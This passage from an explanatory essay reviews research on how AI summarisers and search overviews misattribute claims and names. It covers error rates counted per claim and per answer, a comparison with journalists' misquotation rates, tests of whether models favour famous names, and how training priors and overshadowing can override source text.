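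There were too many overviews for people to check, so the researchers used Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, to split each one into single claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. This produced 98,020 verdicts on 7,491 overviews. Of all claims, 11.0% lacked support: no cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%.

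Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts themselves, and their final labels matched 98 of them. Grok had been too lenient in the other two. A bigger concern is that Xu and colleagues did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which overviews often cite. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site had support there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also raised the rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. The true rate for these searches is therefore probably below 11%.

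The 11% includes some misattributions. If an overview said that Holt proposed the budget cut and the council's minutes named Ruiz, Grok should have marked the claim as contradicted. But the method would miss other wrong credits:

- Grok accepted a claim if any cited page supported it, and an overview typically cited eight. A fact with a link to the wrong newspaper would pass if the right one was also on the list.
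- Namesake merging would often pass for the same reason, since each claim about the two Ana Ruizes would have a page behind it.
- The rules for splitting an overview asked for facts about the world and excluded statements about the sources. "The *Herald* reported that the library would close" would ideally become "the library will close", which removes the credit to the *Herald* before the check begins.

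So far fewer overviews could contain a wrong name than an unsupported claim, though the 11% also leaves out some wrong names. The figure is good evidence that overviews often go beyond their sources, but weak evidence of how often they credit the wrong person or source.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Only 11.0% of the claims lacked support, but 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one such claim, because overviews averaged about 13 claims each.

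The error rate per claim can differ widely from the error rate per summary. Suppose a model writes ten summaries with ten claims each, and ten of the 100 claims credit the wrong person. The error rate per claim is 10%. The error rate per summary is also 10% if all ten errors are in one summary, but it is 100% if each summary has one error.

When errors are independent of each other, a formula links the two rates. If the probability of an error in any one claim is *p*, the probability of at least one error in a summary of *n* claims is

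1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.11 and *n* = 13, this gives 78%. The actual share of overviews with an unsupported claim was lower because such claims cluster. Overviews with at least one had about 2.5 on average. Hagar and colleagues also saw clustering. Gemini and ChatGPT had the same share of faulty answers, but Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations on average and ChatGPT's 1.5. Gemini users would have had more sentences to correct, which can't be seen from the share of faulty answers.

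Longer summaries are more likely to contain a misattribution, even when the error rate per claim is the same. Suppose a model misattributes 2% of its claims, independently of each other. About 10% of its summaries with five claims would contain a misattribution, compared with about 45% of its meeting notes with 30 claims. A rate per summary is useful for deciding whether to check the notes before sending them out, but it is a poor way to compare tools that write at different lengths.

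A third complication is which answers to count in the total. The EBU calculated the share of answers with quotation problems using only answers that contained quotations. Including all answers would give a much lower figure, because most contained no quotations.

| What went wrong | One way to count | Another way to count |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without support in the cited pages (Xu and colleagues) | 11.0% of claims | 58.1% of overviews |
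| Speaker's claim restated as fact (Ramnath and colleagues) | About 5% of sentences | 20.8% of summaries |
| Significant quotation problem (EBU) | 12% of answers with quotations | 4.7% of all answers |
| Any quotation problem (EBU) | 40% of answers with quotations | 15% of all answers |

The figure for sentences assumes one such sentence in each affected summary, the average that Ramnath and colleagues report. Their 192 summaries had 835 sentences.

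The headline figures from these studies (11%, 12%, 20.8%, 30%, 31% and 45%) can't be meaningfully averaged. One is a share of claims, and the others are shares of summaries or answers. The 45% already includes the answers behind the 31% and the 12%. Some evaluators counted every slip, and others only those that could mislead. An average would also give 40 answers about TikTok the same weight as 98,020 claims from Google.

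### How often journalists misquote people

Journalists also get quotations and names wrong, so it is reasonable to ask whether machines do worse. For decades, researchers have measured newspaper errors by sending published stories to the people who appear in them. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares a Swiss survey of this kind with Scott Maier's earlier US survey.

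For each story, the researchers picked one main source, such as an official or a business owner, and sent that person the text with a list of possible errors to mark. The American survey covered 14 newspapers and received 3,287 replies, a response rate of 68%. The Swiss one covered five newspapers and received 504 replies, a rate of 50%. An Italian survey had too few replies to be reliable.

| Error reported by the news source | US stories | Swiss stories |
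|---|---|---|
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Quotes distorted or out of context | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Job title wrong | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Most of the errors seemed minor to the people concerned. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), they rated misquotation at 3.0 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. Swiss sources rated a wrong name most serious, at 3.6.

When minor problems are included, the assistants did worse than the newspapers, with quotation problems in 40% of the relevant answers against misquotations in 21% or more of the stories. The assistants' rate drops to 12% if only problems that could materially mislead a reader are counted, but the 40% is the fairer comparison because the people in the newspaper surveys could report any misquotation, however small.

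Even that comparison is rough. The journalists in the EBU project checked quotations against a written source, whereas the people in the surveys relied largely on memory of what they had said. Porlezza and colleagues cite earlier research in which reporters often insisted their work was accurate, so some of the reported errors were differences of opinion. But the researchers asked only one person per story, so anyone else the reporter had misquoted could not report it. The published categories also do not separate garbled quotations from quotations credited to the wrong person, so the surveys don't show how often human reporters swap speakers.

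Error rates for human writers depend on which errors are counted as much as the rates for machines do. In a later account of the American survey, Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report that nearly half of the stories contained a factual error, and that counting misleading emphasis and other subjective errors raises the share to 61%.

Any such comparison is also limited because an assistant that summarises the news starts from articles that people wrote, so its mistakes add to theirs. If reporters garble 20% of quotations and a summariser independently garbles 10% of the ones it copies, 28% of the quotations in the summaries will be wrong. A better human baseline would come from people who summarise the same articles as the model, with the same evaluators checking both.

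Human journalists may have an advantage because they can correct a story after publication. The EBU stresses that news organisations have robust processes for corrections and wants assistants to be equally accountable, but newspapers' record is less impressive than this implies. Slate describes a study in which Maier looked for corrections to 1,220 newspaper stories that, according to the people in them, contained factual errors. He found corrections for 23, and no newspaper had corrected more than 4.2% of its faulty stories.

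## Do models favour prominent names?

An error rate shows how often summaries give a wrong name, but not whose name they give instead. Some well-known mistakes favour famous people. ChatGPT credited the words of Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, for instance, and an Apple phone alert put Rafael Nadal's name on another tennis player's news. People use examples like these to support three different claims about *prominence*, meaning how often others mention an entity or look it up:

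- Models are less accurate about obscure people than about prominent ones.
- When a model gives a wrong name, it picks a more prominent one than chance would predict.
- When the source text gives the right name, a model replaces it with a more prominent one more often than the reverse. This is *prominence drift*.

A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. It might have learned nothing about Ana Ruiz and still guess that other obscure officials proposed the budget cut. Or it might copy Ruiz's name correctly from a transcript but always guess the mayor without one.

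The comparison with chance matters because even random errors will usually move credit from an obscure person to someone better known. If a summary takes credit from Ruiz, the least-known person at the meeting, whoever receives it will be more prominent. Suppose a model summarises 100 proposals by Ruiz and 100 by Holt, the mayor. If it credits four of Ruiz's to Holt and four of Holt's to Ruiz, there is no drift towards the more prominent name. Seven errors in Holt's favour and one in Ruiz's would suggest drift.

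### Quotations that move to famous speakers

People also credit famous speakers with words first said by someone less famous. Geary reports in *What is Churchillian Drift?* that Nigel Rees, a British editor of quotation books, called this *Churchillian drift*. For example, Churchill or Napoleon gets the credit for a lesser politician's remark.

Shapiro, in *You can quote them*, calls such celebrities "quotation magnets" and traces one example. In 1942 *The Strand Magazine* told of an unnamed official who had ended a sentence in a memo with a preposition. When a colleague objected, the official complained of impertinence "up with which I will not put". The researcher Garson O'Toole found no version naming Churchill before 1945. Ernest Gowers credited the line to Churchill in his 1948 book *Plain Words*, and the attribution is now common. Similarly, the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke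 originated the idea that no plan survives contact with the enemy, but according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?*, commentators before the Iraq war variously credited Eisenhower, Napoleon and Patton.

There are many such cases. Richard Langworth, who has edited four books of authenticated Churchill quotations, estimates in Air & Space Magazine's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill* that Churchill may never have said at least 80 of the famous lines credited to him. But people find these cases by checking quotations credited to the famous. Hardly anyone compiles the sayings of forgotten politicians, so a Churchill line now credited to one of them would probably go unnoticed. The collections show that famous people often get credit for other people's words, but not how much more often this happens than the reverse.

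Human drift towards prominent names usually takes many retellings by people who don't have the original in front of them. A model that learned from those retellings can credit Churchill with the preposition joke without adding any drift of its own. The drift that matters most in a summary happens in a single step, even though the model has the right name in its source text.

### What models know about obscure people

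Quotations are also useful for testing a model's memory. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, built a test called AttriBench from a collection of 500,000 quotations. They kept quotations of 5 to 30 words, used at most ten per author, and dropped any that appeared under more than one author. That last step probably removed many quotations whose attribution had changed over time.

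They measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name. In the original collection, White men had, on average, more than three times as many results as Black women, so a comparison of the two groups would have confused fame with race and gender. To separate them, the researchers matched each author with similarly famous authors from the other groups. This produced two sets:

- 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men
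- 7,656 quotations, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors

The fame of matched authors still typically differed by a factor of about two, but the group averages were almost identical.

Berman and colleagues then asked eleven models to identify the author of each quotation, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right about 25–27% of the time on the set balanced by race and gender, and 21–23% of the time on the other set. Six of the eleven scored below 10% on both sets.

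Most of the wrong answers gave a wrong name rather than no name. On the first set, GPT-5.1 named the right person for about 27% of the quotations, nobody for about 13%, and the wrong person for the remaining 60% or so. Berman and colleagues did not compare the fame of the people wrongly named with that of the real authors, so AttriBench does not show whether the errors favoured famous people.

Berman and colleagues found that accuracy rises with an author's fame. The pattern held for all eleven models and was strongest in the best ones, perhaps because the weakest scored too low for fame to make much difference. The researchers checked their measure of fame against name counts in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and the two mostly agreed. Both measures count names rather than people, so an obscure author who shares a name with a celebrity looks famous. Such mix-ups would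 normally weaken the measured link between fame and accuracy, so the true link may be stronger.

Older research suggests the same. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites findings from 2023 that models answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents cover the fact, and that an entity's popularity predicts whether a model's memory of it is reliable.

Models still make some kinds of error about famous people. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides the false answers of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, into those that draw on what the model has learned about the subject and those that don't. The first kind arose mainly with popular subjects, about which a model may have learned many facts but combine them wrongly.

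There is little evidence on whether the newest models have closed the gap. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models in September and October 2026 for everything they knew about randomly chosen subjects of Wikipedia articles. No model produced more than 35% of the facts in a reference collection. GPT-5.4, the best overall, produced 26%, and the reference collection supported 67% of its statements. Most Wikipedia subjects are not famous, so these results suggest that memory for ordinary subjects is still patchy. But the study did not compare famous subjects with obscure ones, and a model may leave out facts it has stored.

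### Differences that fame does not explain

Even with authors matched by fame, every model identified White men's quotations more accurately than those of any other group in the set balanced by race and gender. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about ten percentage points.

One possible explanation is that White men's names appear next to their quotations more often online, even when the authors are equally famous. Berman and colleagues searched for the exact name and quotation together in 3,188 cases and found similar numbers of matches for all four groups. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an exact search misses shortened and reworded quotations.

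The researchers also measured omitted attribution, which they call suppression. They asked each model to summarise briefly the context in which a quotation was written, without asking for the author. A good answer might or might not name the author, so they compared how often models left out authors from different groups. Averaged over the eleven models, answers named nobody for 47% of White men's quotations and 61% of Black women's.

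Some of this difference could arise because the models recognised fewer of the quotations by women and Black men, and a model that doesn't recognise a quotation is right to name nobody. To rule out this explanation, Berman and colleagues repeated the test with five quotations added to the prompt, each with its author's name. One was always the quotation in question, and the other four were the most similar ones in the collection.

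| Author's group | Nobody named, no names supplied: GPT-5.1 | Nobody named, no names supplied: average of 11 models | Right author missing, name supplied: GPT-5.1 | Right author missing, name supplied: average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 47.1% | 47% | 3.6% | 8% |
| White women | 60.3% | 57% | 3.6% | 9% |
| Black men | 59.8% | 58% | 4.6% | 9% |
| Black women | 63.9% | 61% | 3.9% | 11% |

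Supplying the name removed most of the gap. In this set, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick still favoured White men over every other group by more than chance could explain. Llama 4 Maverick failed to name the right author for 15.1% of White men's quotations and 25.6% of Black women's. In the other set, six models still favoured White authors. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not among them, but the researchers tested these two on only 1,200 quotations per set because of the cost, so the tests could have missed smaller gaps.

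The figures for supplied names also include answers that credited one of the other four authors. The published results do not separate these misattributions from omissions.

Accuracy was close to perfect when the prompt contained the name and asked for it directly, and also when the researchers asked for the context and added "mentioning the author if relevant". So the models could extract the name, and most of the remaining failures depended on whether they treated it as relevant enough to include.

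In summaries, weak knowledge of obscure people therefore matters most when the source text lacks a name and the model relies on memory. If the source names Ruiz, the model doesn't need to have heard of her. It is still unknown whether models leave out obscure names more often than famous ones when the source supplies them, because Berman and colleagues broke down their results for that case by race and gender but not by fame.

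### Whether wrong answers favour famous people

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models wrongly choose famous names. Their test, PopMCQ, has 12,210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one example, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, the most popular option, instead of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici.

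For each question, GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers, some famous and some obscure. The researchers measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024, then built six sets of options. They tested 22 open-weight models on all six sets. The models were small by current standards, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Option set | Wrong options | Average accuracy of the 22 models |
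|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | One high, one medium and one low in popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
| None of the above | The most popular and two of the least popular; "none of the above" is right | 14.5% |

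In the paper's popular trap, the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option averaged −0.88, where −1 is the strongest possible negative link. On questions that five of the models had already answered correctly without seeing any options, the models' wrong answers in the popular trap were more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time.

Both results follow largely from the design. Every wrong option in the popular trap is more popular than the right one, so every error favours a more popular name, whatever its cause. A model that picked options at random would also produce a strong negative correlation. On the largest group of questions, Gemma 3 1B got 24.8% right, no better than guessing, and had a correlation of −0.92. Phi-4, the most accurate model, got 73.4% right and had a weaker correlation of −0.75.

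Accuracy is more informative, and the 22 models were about as accurate when the wrong options were famous as when they were random. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have so little to do with the question. This could hide a real attraction to famous names, but the averages alone show no sign of one.

The researchers also report that 29% of the errors in the popular trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse set. They take this as evidence that popularity rather than ignorance caused those errors. However, overall accuracy was nearly the same in both sets, so models must have answered roughly as many questions correctly in the popular trap but wrongly in the reverse set.

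The reverse set is also doubtful, because the researchers used the random options when a question had too few obscure wrong answers. This probably happened often, since the correlation was only +0.19. In a true reverse set, the right answer is always the most popular option, so the correlation should be about as strong as in the popular trap, but positive.

### Choices among the wrong options

A fairer test is to see which wrong options the models chose. In the popular trap, 56.2% of answers were wrong, and 53.6% of all answers went to one of the two most popular options. So about 95% of the errors went to those two of the three wrong options, compared with the 67% expected if popularity made no difference.

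The figure is hard to believe, though it looks like strong evidence that models favour famous names. For Gemma 3 1B, it would mean choosing the least popular of the four options a quarter of the time and the next least popular only 2.5% of the time. Tied popularity scores might explain this. On the questions that models had already answered correctly without options, only about three-quarters of the errors went to the two most popular names, not far above 67%. These results are consistent with some preference for famous names but don't establish how strong it is.

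The "none of the above" set avoids part of the problem because it offers one famous wrong name and two obscure ones. In the paper's breakdown, models picked the most popular name 34% of the time and the right answer, "none of the above", only 11% of the time. The 14.5% in the table is the average over all four groups of questions. That breakdown leaves 55% for the two obscure names, an average of about 27% each.

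The models therefore favoured the famous name over either obscure one, but only moderately. If they had spread their wrong answers evenly, each name would have received about 30%. The larger effect was their tendency to pick some name rather than "none of the above". This tendency varied widely between models. On one group of questions, Qwen2.5 7B chose "none of the above" 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%. The nearest equivalent in summarisation is a transcript that never identifies who proposed the cut. A model that tends not to leave the question open may supply a name, famous or not.

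Larger models showed clearer evidence of favouring prominent names. Abdallah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, on 874 of the questions. When famous wrong options replaced random ones, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini, and by 5.6 points for o1-mini. With 874 questions, drops of six or seven points are unlikely to be chance, and the test's design does not guarantee them.

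These results are also inconsistent. In the popular trap, the right answer is never one of the two most popular options, so the share of right answers and the share of choices among the top two cannot add up to more than 100%. They add up to 109% for Claude and 107.5% for Gemini, so at least one of the two figures for each model must be wrong. The drops in accuracy are still the best evidence in the paper that famous names mislead capable models, but someone needs to repeat the test, preferably on current models.

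### A test in which fame did not mislead

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found no preference for prominent names in newer models. They paired scientists with very similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, one description is of a theoretical physicist and foreign member of the Royal Society, which fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. It then adds that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten.

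The researchers put 2,925 such questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. When the models saw only the two names and the description, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the pair in 61.3% of the questions, so if fame had no effect, about 61% of the errors should have favoured the more famous scientist. The actual share was lower in every case, between 45% and 57%.

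All eight settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one:

| Model and setting | Error rate when the wrong scientist was more famous | Error rate in the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Models may wrongly choose prominent people less often in this test because they have more information about them. Rejecting Einstein requires only the well-known fact that he won the Nobel Prize, while rejecting an obscure scientist may require an obscure fact.

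Hu and colleagues' result contradicts the idea that models prefer the more famous name whenever they are unsure. It does not refute PopMCQ, because the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues always included a fact that excluded the wrong person, whereas many ordinary questions contain no such fact. Their pairs were also unusually similar.

Models may still have a weak preference when there is no right answer. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave five small open-weight models sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday" and two first names to choose from. The models tended to choose the more common name, but the order of the names, their gender and the age they suggested all had larger effects. This is only indirect evidence about the choice between a mayor and a deputy treasurer, because a person with a common first name isn't necessarily prominent.

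### Replacing a name that the source gives

No published experiment seems to have tested the claim that matters most for summaries, that summarisers replace correct names with more prominent ones more often than the reverse. Such a test would need pairs of source texts that differ only in who did what. For example, a little-known official would propose a cut and a famous mayor would oppose it in one version, and their roles would be switched in the other. Researchers could then count how often summaries swap the names in each direction.

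The individual examples fit the idea of prominence drift. Summaries credited the UN with the Syrian Observatory's death toll and Zelensky with his minister's words, each time replacing a lesser-known name with a better-known one. But these examples have the same weakness as the collections of Churchill quotations. Readers are more likely to notice and repeat an error about a president than one about a deputy minister, so a list of memorable errors will favour famous names even if errors in general do not.

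Song, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, on PEGASUS and BART, two summarisers from before today's chatbots. They first looked for names that a model would predict without the article. They replaced the article with a single full stop, gave the model the beginning of the reference summary, and checked how probable the next name was, which directly measures the name's prior.

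They then replaced the expected name with another throughout the article and the reference summary, for example turning Daniel Radcliffe into Rupert Grint. A summariser that relied only on its source should have been as ready to write the new name as the old one. The researchers measured the difference as

*p*(old name | original article) − *p*(new name | altered article),

where each probability also depends on the words of the summary up to that point, and is measured at the name's first token.

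For PEGASUS trained on XSum, the new name's probability was 55 percentage points lower when the model rated it a fairly likely replacement, and 63 points lower when it was among the least likely. For the same model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, whose summaries copy more of the source, the differences were smaller, at 24 and 30 points. So these models were less likely to write an unexpected name, even when the article stated it clearly.

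This is good evidence that a model's prior expectation of a name can compete with the source, but it doesn't show prominence drift. Song and colleagues deliberately started with names the model already expected, which made a drop in probability likely. A lower probability also doesn't mean the finished summary contained the old name. When they automatically scored complete summaries for agreement with the article, the scores fell by only about two points on XSum and half a point on the other collection, and less expected names did not consistently do worse.

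A model may expect a less famous name when it fits the context better. In an article about the cast of the Harry Potter films, for example, it may expect Rupert Grint more than the president of the United States. Song and colleagues varied how well names fitted the context but did not vary how well known the people were.

Other researchers have changed names in source texts for different reasons. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) does so to look for gender bias. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), replacing Donald Trump's name with Joe Biden's in news articles, or the reverse, changed the summaries beyond the name itself. This shows that a name alone can influence a summary, but because both men are famous, it doesn't show whether models favour a famous person over an obscure one.

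Tests suggest that newer models seldom let a famous name override the right information when they are given it in a short, simple task. When Hu and colleagues gave the models full profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. Berman and colleagues found almost perfect accuracy when they supplied the author's name and asked for it. But both tests used short prompts with a clear question and only a few candidates. A long council debate has many speakers, pronouns and overlapping subjects, and no one asks the summariser directly who proposed the cut. If prominence drift occurs in current models, it is more likely to appear in summaries of such debates.

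## Why a model may prefer the better-known name

Whether a summary credits the budget cut to Holt or to Ruiz depends on how probable each name was before the model took account of the transcript, and on how strongly the transcript supports one over the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the two. For a transcript *x*,

*p*(Holt | *x*) / *p*(Ruiz | *x*) = [*p*(Holt) / *p*(Ruiz)] × [*p*(*x* | Holt) / *p*(*x* | Ruiz)].

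The first ratio on the right gives the prior odds. The second compares how likely this transcript would be if Holt had proposed the cut with how likely it would be if Ruiz had.

Suppose the prior favours Holt by 50 to 1 and the transcript favours Ruiz by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 20 in Holt's favour, so the model names her with a probability of 71%. If the transcript is clearer and favours Ruiz by 1,000 to 1, that probability drops to about 5%. If the transcript contains no clue, the prior alone gives Holt a probability of 98%.

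This calculation is simplified. A language model does not calculate the two ratios separately, it has more than two names to choose from, and it can leave the name out. The outcome also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, a probability of 71% produces "Holt" every time and a probability of 5% never does. The calculation is still useful because it predicts that fame should matter little when the source text is clear, and a great deal when the text is ambiguous or does not give the name.

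It also shows why a prior is hard to get rid of. If mayors do propose most budget cuts, a model that favors the mayor in unclear cases will make fewer mistakes. But in most of its remaining mistakes, it will credit the mayor with cuts that people like Ruiz proposed.

### How a name gains a high prior

The obvious explanation for a high prior is repetition in the training text, but this is hard to check because most companies keep that text secret. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training text. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of text. For each type, they chose the 200 entities with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest from a random sample of 5,000.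 They then asked two OLMo models to pick the more popular entity in every pair, and converted the answers into a ranking.

For people, the correlation between this ranking and the number of mentions was 0.82 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.84 for the one with 32 billion, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the 200 most-mentioned people and the 200 least-mentioned. Within the most-mentioned group, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.60, and within the least-mentioned group they were only 0.15 and 0.14. So the models could tell famous people from obscure ones but could barely rank the obscure people.

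Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements match the training text more closely than they match real popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. Their published correlations do not test this directly, because they compare the judgements and the page views with the number of mentions, but not with each other.

A correlation also doesn't prove that the mentions caused the judgements. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers better evidence of cause. It describes models trained on text with most names replaced by placeholders. These models did little better than chance when answering factual questions from memory.

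*You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested how likely models are to write a person's name, rather than whether they rate that person as popular, by giving them a first name and checking which word they predicted next. After "Donald" alone, GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "Trump" a probability of 71%. The probability was 99% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and still 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", a sentence unlikely to be about Donald Trump.

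The most probable surname also changed with the kind of text. "Marco" led to "Rubio" with a probability of 98% in the sentence about CNN, but to "Polo" with 68% after "A newly published biography of". News summaries therefore favour people who are often in the news. If a transcript calls someone only "Marco", the model may give one surname a high probability before it reaches any evidence of who he is.

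Shwartz and colleagues then tested whether such associations affect reading. They wrote short passages about two people, asked a question about each passage, and swapped the two names. For five models trained on a standard set of reading questions, the swap changed between 7% and 16% of answers. For one of these models, RoBERTa-large, it changed 35% of answers when the pair included "Hillary", but also 20% for "Emily" and 18% for "Christopher", so fame can explain only part of the effect. The swap changed at most 2.5% of answers from two models trained on puzzles about which of two people a sentence refers to.

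### Overshadowing

In *overshadowing*, a common association suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe it with two sets of training statements. Those in the common set have the form

*Y*ₐ | [*X*_share ⊙ *x*ₐ],

and those in the rare set have the form

*Y*_b | [*X*_share ⊙ *x*_b].

Here *X*_share is the wording that both sets share, *x*ₐ and *x*_b are the words that distinguish them, and *Y*ₐ and *Y*_b are the correct continuations. The symbol ⊙ means that the distinguishing words go somewhere inside the shared wording. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives *X*_share with *x*_b but continues with *Y*ₐ.

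In the paper's main example, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The shared wording is "A famous … in North Korea is", and the distinguishing word *x*_b is "singer". The model responds as if that word were missing and gives the name it most strongly associates with the shared wording.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues divide the probability of the common answer where it is wrong by its probability where it is right:

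*R* = *p*(*Y*ₐ | *X*_share ⊙ *x*_b) / *p*(*Y*ₐ | *X*_share ⊙ *x*ₐ).

If a model named Kim in 90% of answers about politicians and 45% of answers about singers, *R* would be 0.5. They then define *P* as the number of common statements in the training text divided by the number of rare ones, and report that

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*_c),

where α and *P*_c are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*: an increase from 2:1 to 4:1 has the same effect as one from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm keeps growing and a probability cannot exceed 1.

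The researchers tested the law by training models on sentences of random tokens, so that nothing the models had learned elsewhere could interfere. They varied *P* from 2:1 to 100:1, and *R* rose as the formula predicts. The training data contained no false statements, so misinformation cannot have caused the errors.

They also trained existing models on made-up facts in ordinary English. In one task, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the models tended to place the sixth in Dubai as well. The law fitted to random tokens predicted the error rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8%.

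The distinguishing words also matter less when they make up a smaller part of the sentence. *R* rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the sentence's total length to the length of the distinguishing part. In the example, this ratio is 7 for "singer". This could lead to misattribution when people are identified by job title. "The deputy mayor proposed the cut" differs from a statement about the mayor only by the word "deputy", and a summary that drops it credits the cut to Holt.

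Zhang and colleagues also give examples from larger models. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, credited Kaplan with a paper on scaling laws that Yi Tay wrote. Kaplan had written a different, better-known paper on the subject. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, an OLMo model listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both famous men.

These cases are striking, but they were selected. The law concerns how often an association appears in training, which is not quite the same as fame. Kim Jong Un is more famous than any North Korean singer and more often linked to the country, so that example cannot separate fame from frequency. The Dubai task can, because its events were invented, and frequency alone was enough to cause the error. However, none of the training experiments involved summaries. The models had to recall an answer, whereas a summariser has a text that states it.

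### A prior that overrides the source text

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found cases where a model's prior associations overrode the source text in its summaries. They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality. They changed only the person's name, replacing it with that of someone from another country. Then they counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

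One biography of the French sprinter Antoine Richard was altered to call him "Naoki Tsukahara", but it still described him as "a former athlete from France" and a French champion. BART's summary said he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", though the altered text mentioned neither Tokyo nor his parents.

The researchers also measured the prior itself. They gave each model the prompt "[Name] is a citizen of" without any biography and checked whether the model's top prediction was the country associated with the name.

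| Region of the new name | Wrong nationality in BART's summaries | Wrong nationality in PEGASUS's summaries | Country guessed from the name alone, BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |

Across countries, the correlation between guessing the nationality from the name and inventing it in a summary was about 0.8 for both models. PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copied longer stretches of the source. Training BART on two other collections of news articles also reduced the errors, but the correlations were still 0.91 and 0.94.

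This is the best direct evidence that a prior can override a clear statement in the source text, at least in summarisers from before today's chatbots. It is not evidence about prominence, because the pattern was similar when Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names that did not come from Wikipedia. BART invented a nationality for 32% of Vietnamese names and 26% of Chinese ones, but only 4% of German and 2% of French ones. The models were reacting to the kind of name rather than to a particular famous person. They also gave the right person a wrong attribute, whereas prominence drift gives an attribute to the wrong person.

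### Passages that contradict the model's memory

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of prominence. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout with another entity. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

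The researchers measured this with a memorisation ratio,

*M*_R = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. The main model was T5, a Google model from 2019. When they trained it on a set of questions from Google searches, it repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time. When they trained it on questions about news articles, the figure was as high as 75%. In both cases it also gave many answers that were neither the original nor the substitute.

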